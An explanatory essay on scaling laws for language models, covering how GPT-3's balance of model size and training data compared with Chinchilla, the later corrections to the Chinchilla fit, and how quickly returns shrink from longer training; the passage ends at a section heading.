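# Whether the gains of GPT-3-era language models were one-time improvements or a continuing trend

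## What is being asked about GPT-3-era models, and what counts as a one-time gain?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, announced it in May 2020, when no one had trained a larger neural network. Over the next three years, several laboratories built models a fraction of its size that matched or beat it. Whether forecasters should expect similar gains to continue is disputed. If developers can still draw on the sources of the improvement, it is part of a trend that forecasters can reasonably extend. If developers have used those sources up, the improvement was a one-time gain, and 2020 to 2023 is a poor guide to later years.

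### The quantities involved

A language model is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set their values by training the model on text split into word fragments, called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The number of parameters (N) is the model's size, and the number of training tokens (D) is the amount of data. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from filtered web pages. Books and English Wikipedia were given extra weight, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the web pages.

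Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is easier to picture. On the Penn Treebank, an old standard collection of text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among twenty equally likely words. The previous best for a model with no training on that task was 35.8. These perplexities correspond to losses of 3.02 and 3.58, so a drop in loss that looks modest can be a large improvement.

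Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out the adjustments afterwards costs about twice as much as the prediction itself, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

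The formula leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which typically make up less than a tenth of the total in models like these. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, an essay from about early 2024, puts GPT-3's training at 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips running for 14.8 days.

The formula also implies a trade-off between model size and data, since halving the parameters and doubling the training text leaves the compute unchanged. Few people paid attention to this trade-off in 2020, because increasing size seemed to be working so well. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens, and found that loss kept falling along the smooth curve traced by earlier, smaller models. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written that year, describes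 its author's surprise that the curve had not bent by about 100 billion parameters, and concludes that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful. Two years later DeepMind (2022), Google's AI laboratory, pointed out that developers had been using their extra compute to add parameters while leaving the data at around 300 billion tokens, and its smaller model Chinchilla showed that this was the wrong balance.

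GPT-3, as first announced, had been trained only to predict the next token. Brown and colleagues steered it by putting a few worked examples before each question. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after next-token training, such as instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests carried out well) and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers).

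### The claim

The view examined here is that small models got smarter mainly because developers trained them for longer, on far more text relative to their size than GPT-3 had. It also holds that the period's other techniques, such as tidier network designs, cleaner data and instruction tuning, gave one-time gains. The view has no single author or founding paper, and some people hold it more strongly than others. Together, its two claims imply that further progress has to come from spending more on training, and that the nearly free improvements have run out.

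Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives two uncontroversial reasons why small models improved. Developers overtrained them, meaning that they trained them on more text than is optimal for a fixed compute budget, to get a model that is cheap to run. They also used distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger existing one. Meta's Llama 3 70B used more training compute than Llama 2 70B, although the two models are the same size.

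Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scaling of language models, gave what is probably the nearest thing to a careful written version around the start of 2025. He uses "algorithmic improvement" only for reaching the same loss, on text from the same dataset, with less compute. Overtraining does not meet this definition. If a developer starts with a compute-optimal model (one whose split between size and data gives the lowest loss for the budget), cuts its parameters to a third and gives it ten times the text, training takes about three times as much compute. On Nesov's reading of published curves, the loss comes out about the same. The resulting model is cheaper to run, but the developer has not found a way to get a better model from a given training budget. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3's poor balance of size and data wasted only about half its compute, since a well-balanced model could have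 reached its loss with roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Nesov grants that data and post-training also improved, but he holds that their effect is bounded and creates an illusion of progress in next-token training. He guessed that the real gain in training efficiency since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was about threefold. He said the bound applies as long as reinforcement learning does not take off, and post-training for reasoning has since become a main focus of the leading labs.

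His version is narrower than the loose one, and the difference affects whether overtraining counts as progress. It does for someone who wants to know what a cheap model can do on a single machine, but not for someone who wants to know how good the best model can get for a billion dollars. Much of the disagreement over GPT-3's small successors comes from people answering one of these questions with evidence about the other.

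### A common unit: the compute-equivalent gain

Comparing techniques requires a shared measure, since there is no obvious way to compare a ten-point gain on a mathematics test with a 10% reduction in loss. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses training compute as that measure. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same benefit.

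Suppose a developer uses 10^22 FLOP to train a model that answers 40 percent of the questions on some test. With a new technique and the same compute, the model answers 50 percent. Without the technique, reaching 50 percent would take 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two compute figures, which is 5.

When a technique's gain is measured by comparing two training runs, both should be compute-optimal. Otherwise, the estimate includes compute that the baseline wasted. For example, Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters with extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had used over twenty times as much compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 20-fold. But GPT-3 had too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on, and part of the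 estimated gain comes from that inefficiency.

The figure also depends on which test is used. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives the example of synthetic training data that consists mostly of code, where the gain will look larger on a programming test than on a test of general knowledge. For some abilities, the measure is not useful at all. No amount of extra compute would have taught GPT-3, which handled only text, to interpret images, so the gain from adding images to training would be infinite. A gain of 5 on one test also does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with nearly everything, while a technique such as giving the model a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

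### Corrections, repeatable methods and successions

"One-time" and "continuing" sound like opposites, but at least three patterns hide behind the two words.

Correcting a mistake produces a one-time gain in performance, because the same mistake cannot be fixed again. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter. Once developers learned that this was far too few, they changed the ratio, and their models improved for the same money.

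A repeatable method is one that a developer can apply again at greater strength. The obvious example in 2020 was enlarging the model. Brown and colleagues list the steps that led up to GPT-3, in which language models grew from 100 million parameters to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and then 17 billion. Each step applied the same idea at greater expense. The gains from such a method can shrink with repetition, but they don't end after the first use.

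The remaining pattern is a series of different one-time gains that together make a trend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described it in 2025 in a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026. He said that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and occasionally of about 10. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* bases its whole calculation on five one-time gains: a better version of GPT-3's network design (a factor of 2.5), a design that switches on only part of the network for each token (2.5), OpenAI's unpublished methods (3.5), the corrected balance of size and data (3.0) and better data (2.2). Its central estimate is that a model as good as GPT-3 would need 170 times less compute. Spread over four years, that would be a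 gain of about 3.6 times a year.

That estimate is uncertain because its largest factor is a guess about methods that OpenAI has never described, and the essay cites no training run that put all the pieces together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a separate concern about double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the share of the chips' capacity in use drops from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60 percent, they may count this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, while an outsider would see a larger cluster running at the same efficiency as before.

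Even if every technique from 2020 to 2023 produced only a one-time gain, the overall trend was not necessarily a one-time improvement. That depends on whether new techniques kept producing such gains.

### Why three years of data cannot settle it

If the compute needed to match GPT-3 fell threefold in each of three years, or 27-fold in all, the cause could be a single correction that laboratories adopted piecemeal, a repeatable method that they pushed harder every year, or three unrelated discoveries. The record would be the same in each case until the fourth year. Then the correction would yield nothing more, the method would yield as much as someone was willing to pay for, and progress through discoveries would depend on there being another one.

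The historical record is hard to interpret because developers changed their network designs, data, training lengths and post-training at the same time, and the leading companies stopped publishing the details. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that many estimates of the yearly gain are based on only a few models, and that estimates across studies range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

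A single change can look like continuous progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a thought experiment that draws on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Around 2018, the field moved from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Suppose the Transformer's advantage was ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and nobody improved the algorithms in between. Someone comparing the two dates would still record an extra tenfold gain from that one switch, equivalent to about 39 percent a year for seven years.

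### Four tests

Four questions help to sort the gains, and a technique can pass one and fail another.

One test of a one-time gain is whether developers can repeat it. They can keep adding compute and reinforcement learning, but they can correct a formula only once. Cleaner data falls in between, because filtering junk out of a given collection works once, while developers can keep commissioning new expert material as long as they can pay for it.

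*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates scale-invariant progress, which improves ability equally at small and large compute budgets, from scale-dependent progress, which can improve it much more at large ones. If a technique is worth a factor of 3 at 10^21 FLOP and 30 at 10^24 FLOP, its benefit keeps growing until budgets stop rising. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts many past improvements as scale-dependent and treats that as a weak reason to distrust projections from past progress.

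One test of whether a gain is one-time is whether it has a ceiling. A chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time, and a parameter cannot take up less than one bit of storage. Distillation is limited because a company building the best model in the world has no better model to copy. But a ceiling can be a long way off. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess that engineering work of this kind could be worth a factor of 20 over a slapdash first version, and perhaps a factor of 3 even many months later.

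Later progress can depend on a one-time gain. The move to the Transformer happened once, and the later models discussed here are built on it. Davidson and colleagues report a similar dependence in post-training, where many techniques start to work only when the underlying model is large enough. A forecaster who assumes that larger training runs will bring no further gains, but still projects gains from post-training, may be leaving out the scale that made post-training work.

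## Why did smaller models trained on more text beat GPT-3?

GPT-3 was easy to beat for its size because OpenAI had designed it using a mistaken rule for dividing a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. The rule favoured size far too strongly. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022, and their model Chinchilla beat GPT-3 with 40 percent as many parameters. The correction explains only part of this result, because Chinchilla had other advantages, including nearly twice GPT-3's training compute.

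### The 2020 rule

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the rule four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. Most of them worked at OpenAI. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell along smooth curves as size, data or compute grew. They then worked out which model size gave the lowest loss for each compute budget (C):

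N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

The symbol ∝ means "grows in proportion to". Under this rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times larger but train it on only about 3.5 times as much text. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data". In its experiments, large models learned more from each token, reaching a given loss after less text than small ones, so the best plan seemed to be to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving.

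Kaplan and colleagues also had a formula for the lowest loss that any model could reach with a given amount of text. If data grew as slowly as their rule recommended, the predicted loss would eventually fall below that limit, which is impossible. They calculated that it would reach the limit at around 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP of compute, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws had to break down at or before that point. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute later the same year.

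Brown and colleagues at OpenAI explain that, because of Kaplan's analysis, they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. They didn't follow the rule exactly. At GPT-3's budget, the fitted rule implies a model of several hundred billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Other developers then trained even larger models on about the same amount of text. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. In the table below, compute is 6 × N × D.

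| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

Rae and colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news and code, but they trained Gopher on only 12.8 percent of it. They used the same 300 billion tokens for all six models in the Gopher family, the smallest of which had 44 million parameters. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, present their model as a continuation of the trend towards larger models, and much of their paper is about the engineering needed to fit one across thousands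 of chips. A later DeepMind team traced the habit of using 300 billion tokens to Kaplan's rule and to GPT-3's example. The link to Kaplan's rule is documented for GPT-3, but for Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG the explanation is a plausible account by researchers who knew the field well and had helped to build Gopher.

### Three ways of finding the best balance

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revisited how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. They estimated the best balance in three ways, partly to check their own methods.

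One method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" was to train each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest, and record the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 compute levels, the run with the lowest loss gave the best model size and number of training tokens. Both grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

They also trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, giving the smaller models more text so that every run at a given budget used the same compute. Plotting final loss against model size produced a U-shaped curve for each budget. Models to the left of the lowest point were too small to make full use of their text, and models to the right were too large to be trained on enough text within the budget. The model size at the lowest point grew with compute as C^0.49, and the amount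 of training text grew as C^0.51.

Finally, they fitted a single formula for loss to all the runs and solved it for the best balance, which gave exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data. All three results are far from Kaplan's 0.73 and 0.27. They imply that a developer who doubles the model should also double the text, and that one with 100 times the compute should make both about ten times larger. When they repeated the fixed-budget experiment on a different collection of web text and on computer code, they got size exponents of 0.50 and 0.53, so the result did not depend on DeepMind's particular data.

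The estimated optimum was roughly 20 tokens of training text per parameter. A model of GPT-3's size therefore needed around 4 trillion tokens, about 13 times what it got. That much training would also have cost about 13 times as much, so OpenAI would have had to train a smaller model on more text to reach this ratio on the same budget.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The simple formula for compute gives a slightly higher figure for Chinchilla than for Gopher, but a fuller count puts Gopher at around 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the two used about the same amount of compute.

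The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 academic subjects. BIG-bench is a varied collection of tasks, and DeepMind used 62 of them.

| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench | not given | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 70.1 | 74.9 |
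| HellaSwag (most likely next event) | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 60.5 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 29.9 | 28.2 | 35.5 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and tied on two. It did worse on college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Its MMLU score was also higher than the 63.4 percent that a group of 73 forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, which was still more than a year away. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests used for both models, with about two-thirds as much compute.

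The comparison with Gopher is good evidence that balance matters, but it isn't perfectly controlled. Hoffmann and colleagues also used a better version of the procedure that adjusts the parameters, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly changed the mix of text. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the new procedure and the more precise copy clearly lowered the loss by themselves. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training text was more likely to include passages from the tests. The researchers therefore gave less weight to its lead in predicting text than to its exam results.

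A smaller experiment in the same paper is a better-controlled test. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, the best model size was 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's rule and 2.86 billion under the new analysis. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model close to each size, with the same proportions and settings, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

Most of Chinchilla's lead over GPT-3 on MMLU has some cause other than the balance of size and data. The lead is nearly 24 points, but Gopher had already scored 16 points above GPT-3. Gopher was larger than GPT-3 and was trained on the same number of tokens, so its size and data were even further out of balance. It also used more compute and different training text, which Rae and colleagues had filtered carefully. On Winogrande and Natural Questions, however, GPT-3 and Gopher scored about the same, and the whole improvement came with Chinchilla.

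### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted makes it possible to see where GPT-3 fell short:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain what word a person will write next. The N term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the D term is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Each penalty shrinks as its quantity grows, but increasing one quantity can make up for a shortage of the other only up to a point.

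For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from its limited training text. Compared with GPT-3, Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss by 0.022, but its extra text lowered it by 0.088. These figures are predictions for models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's methods, so they show the effect of GPT-3's balance between model size and training text but don't reproduce the loss OpenAI measured.

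The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed compute budget between model size and data. The loss is lowest when a 1 percent increase in either would reduce it by the same amount. Each reduction is proportional to the corresponding penalty multiplied by its exponent. For GPT-3, the products are 0.34 × 0.061 = 0.021 for size and 0.28 × 0.251 = 0.070 for data, so a small increase in training text would have lowered its loss more than three times as much as the same percentage increase in parameters.

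### What a replication corrected

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published coefficients were wrong. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a chart. They used each point's position in the image file to work out the model's size and compute, and converted the point's colour into a loss, accurate to about 0.01. This gave them 245 training runs. They excluded five with very little text per parameter, which the formula fits badly, and refitted the formula to the other 240.

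The published margins of error were suspiciously narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent for size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The formula also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the paper's other two methods implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind used.

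There were two causes. DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the result was so small that the program stopped before finding the best coefficients. One of the lead researchers on the DeepMind paper confirmed this. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D, the number of training tokens, is so large, the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

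The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The corrected fit gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter and a size exponent of 0.51, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. The correction therefore strengthened the case for equal scaling, but it changes the worked example, as the table shows. Differences of 0.001 in the sums are due to rounding.

| Model and formula | Unavoidable loss | Size penalty | Data penalty | Total |
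|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, published formula | 1.690 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| Chinchilla, published formula | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| GPT-3, corrected formula | 1.817 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Chinchilla, corrected formula | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Under the corrected formula, lack of data still accounts for most of GPT-3's avoidable loss, a little over two-thirds, but Chinchilla's advantage roughly halves, from 0.066 to 0.035. The published formula implies that even an infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have done very slightly worse than Chinchilla. With the corrected formula, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters could have matched Chinchilla using nearly seven times as much compute. That estimate is rough, because the formula is least reliable for models trained on so little text per parameter.

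About half of Chinchilla's predicted lead over GPT-3 came from a better balance between parameters and training tokens, and the other half came from more compute. Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 1.9 times as much as GPT-3. With GPT-3's compute, the corrected formula recommends about 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.992. Rebalancing GPT-3 this way would have lowered its predicted loss by 0.016, and Chinchilla's extra compute accounts for the remaining 0.018 of its lead.

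Later work mostly supports the revised rule. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differed by up to 15.2 percent from those implied by the models' stated dimensions. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 training tokens per parameter each time. The form of the equation is less settled. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that combines features of Kaplan's and DeepMind's. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula had less than half the error of DeepMind's when extrapolating to larger models or to more data.

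The best ratio of tokens to parameters can also differ from DeepMind's figure of 20. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that better text shifts the best balance towards larger models and fewer tokens, while another team found that its own models did best with more than 20 tokens per parameter. Nobody in this debate has returned to defending a ratio of one or two.

### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

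Kaplan and colleagues were careful researchers with a lot of data, and their curves fitted it well. But their mistakes distorted the results for small models much more than for large ones. This had a large effect because their rule for scaling up depended on the slope of a line fitted to those results, and an error at one end changes the slope. They then extended the line a long way, since GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of their largest model.

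Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) traced the errors experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They started from a set-up close to Kaplan's and corrected one thing at a time, analysing over 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Their reproduction gave a size exponent of 0.84 on one of two collections of web text, compared with 0.88 from Kaplan's data before an adjustment for the number of tokens processed per step.

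The largest correction concerned the model's last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted its parameters or its compute. Leaving it out missed about 10 percent of the compute in the new study's larger models, but about 90 percent in the smallest. The small models therefore looked far smaller than they were, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did. Counting the last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71.

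Another error was in the warm-up, the start of training, when developers gradually increase the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up, about 1.6 billion tokens long, for every model. For a small model, that could be more text than the whole run should have needed. Small models therefore appeared to need more data than they did, and the need for data appeared to grow slowly as models got larger. Matching the warm-up to each model's size lowered the exponent to 0.60.

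Most of the remaining gap closed when Porian and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each model size. Kaplan and colleagues had processed about half a million tokens between adjustments to the model's weights, for every model size. A small model's weights are then adjusted only a few hundred times on its best budget, which is probably too few. With the settings tuned, the exponent was 0.50, and the predicted best size at Chinchilla's budget was within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

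Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly by calculation. They assumed DeepMind's loss formula was correct and worked out what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured if they had used small models and left out the embeddings, the parameters that convert tokens into numbers the network can process. By their estimate, embeddings make up half of a model with 20 million parameters and well under 1 percent of one as large as GPT-3. Their simulated version of the 2020 study gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. To check this, they also trained five tiny models. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

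The two teams disagree about how much the other errors mattered. Pearce and Song treat the parameter count as the main cause, but Porian and colleagues point out that this explains the adjusted exponent of 0.73 and not the original 0.88. Both teams agree that DeepMind's own explanation was wrong. Kaplan's team had reduced the size of the adjustments towards the end of training on the same schedule for every run, and Hoffmann and colleagues blamed this schedule because it suited only the longest runs. When Porian and colleagues matched the schedule to each run, the exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57, and their final result of 0.50 used no reduction at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a related explanation, attributing the mistake to extrapolation from the early part of unfinished training runs.

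Kaplan and colleagues sensibly left out the embeddings, because without them models with different numbers of layers fell onto a single curve. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that this kind of choice can be risky. When they multiplied every parameter count in DeepMind's data by the same factor, the recommended ratio of text to parameters still stayed constant as compute grew. But when they added or subtracted a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, the exponent on the size term ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, which was enough to make the best ratio rise or fall with scale.

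### Why developers could make this correction only once

Once developers had adopted the new ratio, they had little more to gain from rebalancing model size and training text, because DeepMind's fixed-budget plots show that loss changes little near the ideal size. By the corrected formula, a model twice or half the ideal size needs only about a fifth more compute to reach the same loss. GPT-3 was more than three times the ideal size for its budget. Developers who are within a factor of two can still refine the ratio for better data or a new network design, but the benefit is small. Developers who overtrain a model go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, but they do so to save on running costs.

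DeepMind's correction was more valuable at larger compute budgets. At 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's rule recommended a model only about 1.6 times the size that DeepMind recommended. That ratio grows by a factor of about 1.7 with every tenfold increase in compute, so at Gopher's budget Kaplan's rule would have produced a model about seven times too large. According to the corrected formula, following Kaplan's rule would have wasted less than a tenth of the compute at 10^21 FLOP and around 70 percent at Gopher's budget. A university group training small models in 2022 therefore gained almost nothing from DeepMind's discovery, while a company planning a successor to GPT-3 avoided an expensive mistake.

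## How quickly do the returns from longer training and larger models shrink?

Once a developer has balanced model size against training text, lowering the loss further requires more compute. The developer can enlarge the model and its text together, or keep the model small and train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Returns shrink either way, but much faster for the small model, whose size also limits how low its loss can go.

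### Each tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left

In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, the avoidable part of the loss follows a power law if the developer always splits compute in the best way:

avoidable loss ∝ C^(−αβ / (α + β))

Here α is the exponent on model size and β the exponent on data. The published values, 0.34 and 0.28, give an exponent on compute of −0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable loss by 10^−0.154, or about 0.70, a 30 percent reduction. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected coefficients give a 34 percent reduction. The table starts from GPT-3's compute, divided optimally between model size and data.

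| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable loss, published fit | Drop | Avoidable loss, corrected fit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 × 10^23 | 0.264 | – | 0.175 | – |
| 3.15 × 10^24 | 0.185 | 0.079 | 0.116 | 0.059 |
| 3.15 × 10^25 | 0.130 | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.039 |
| 3.15 × 10^26 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.026 |

The fraction of avoidable loss removed is the same in every row, but the absolute drop shrinks each time. Under the corrected fit, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.059. A second drop of that size would take more than fifty times as much compute again, and a third would be impossible because slightly less than 0.059 of avoidable loss would remain. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times the compute under the published fit and about 50 times under the corrected one.

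Under a power law, the avoidable loss falls by the same percentage each time the budget grows tenfold. Progress can therefore continue despite diminishing returns if budgets grow tenfold at regular intervals, but it fades quickly if they grow by a fixed number of dollars a year. Developers can keep enlarging the model and its training text together to reduce the loss, as long as they have enough money and text.

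### A small model trained for longer

A developer who fixes the model's size can shrink only one of the formula's two penalties. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the published formula becomes:

L = 1.69 + 0.183 + 410.7 / D^0.28

However long a 7-billion-parameter model trains, its loss stays above 1.69 + 0.183, or about 1.87. To match GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.002, it has to bring its data penalty down to 0.130, which takes about 3.2 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what GPT-3 used. On these numbers, longer training alone would let a model one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's size match its loss.

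The result depends heavily on the coefficients, though.

| Training text for a 7-billion-parameter model | Tokens per parameter | Loss, published fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion tokens | 20 | 2.184 | 2.173 |
| 1.4 trillion | 200 | 2.036 | 2.074 |
| 14 trillion | 2,000 | 1.958 | 2.031 |
| 140 trillion | 20,000 | 1.918 | 2.013 |
| Unlimited | – | 1.873 | 1.999 |
| *GPT-3, for comparison* | 1.7 | 2.002 | 2.009 |

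Using DeepMind's unrounded coefficients raises the requirement from 3.2 to 5.4 trillion tokens, which still takes less compute than GPT-3. The corrected fit raises it to about 365 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times GPT-3's compute.

The gap is so large because the comparison depends on a small difference between two penalties. The unavoidable loss is the same for both models, so it cancels out. Under either fit, the 7-billion-parameter model's size penalty is about 0.122 higher than GPT-3's, so it can match GPT-3 only if its data penalty is lower by the same amount. The published fit puts GPT-3's data penalty at 0.251, so the small model's can be as high as about 0.129. With the corrected fit, GPT-3's data penalty is only 0.132, and the small model's has to fall to about 0.010.

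The figure of 365 trillion is unreliable because the formula is not accurate enough to settle a difference in loss of 0.010. In *Skaling*, Meta's researchers used DeepMind's type of formula to predict the loss of training runs that used a lot of compute from runs that used less. For models with 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, the predictions were wrong by 1.9 percent on average, or about 0.04 on a loss of 2. The unavoidable loss is also poorly known. On one collection of runs, changing the formula moved the estimate from 0.45 to 0.03, because none of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off.

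Under the corrected fit, a model with 20 billion parameters matches GPT-3's predicted loss after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the published fit, it needs even less compute. Longer training could therefore plausibly make up for a model being a ninth of GPT-3's size, but it is an open question whether it could do so for a model a twenty-fifth of the size.

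Direct measurements show the same flattening without relying on a formula. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 134-million-parameter model on different amounts of text, tuning the settings each time. They started at 12.5 tokens per non-embedding parameter and doubled the text five times, which lowered the loss by 0.093, 0.072, 0.060, 0.045 and then 0.034. Each doubling after the first added twice as much text as the one before, but the improvement was roughly a fifth to a quarter smaller.

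Their results also show that enlarging both the model and its training text lowers loss much more than enlarging the text alone. A 271-million-parameter model trained on 100 tokens per parameter had a loss of 2.277. Their fitted law predicts that ten times the text would lower this to 2.175. A model about three times as large, also trained on 100 tokens per parameter, reached 2.045 with roughly 11 times the compute. That reduction is more than twice as large for a similar increase in compute.

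### Why developers overtrain anyway

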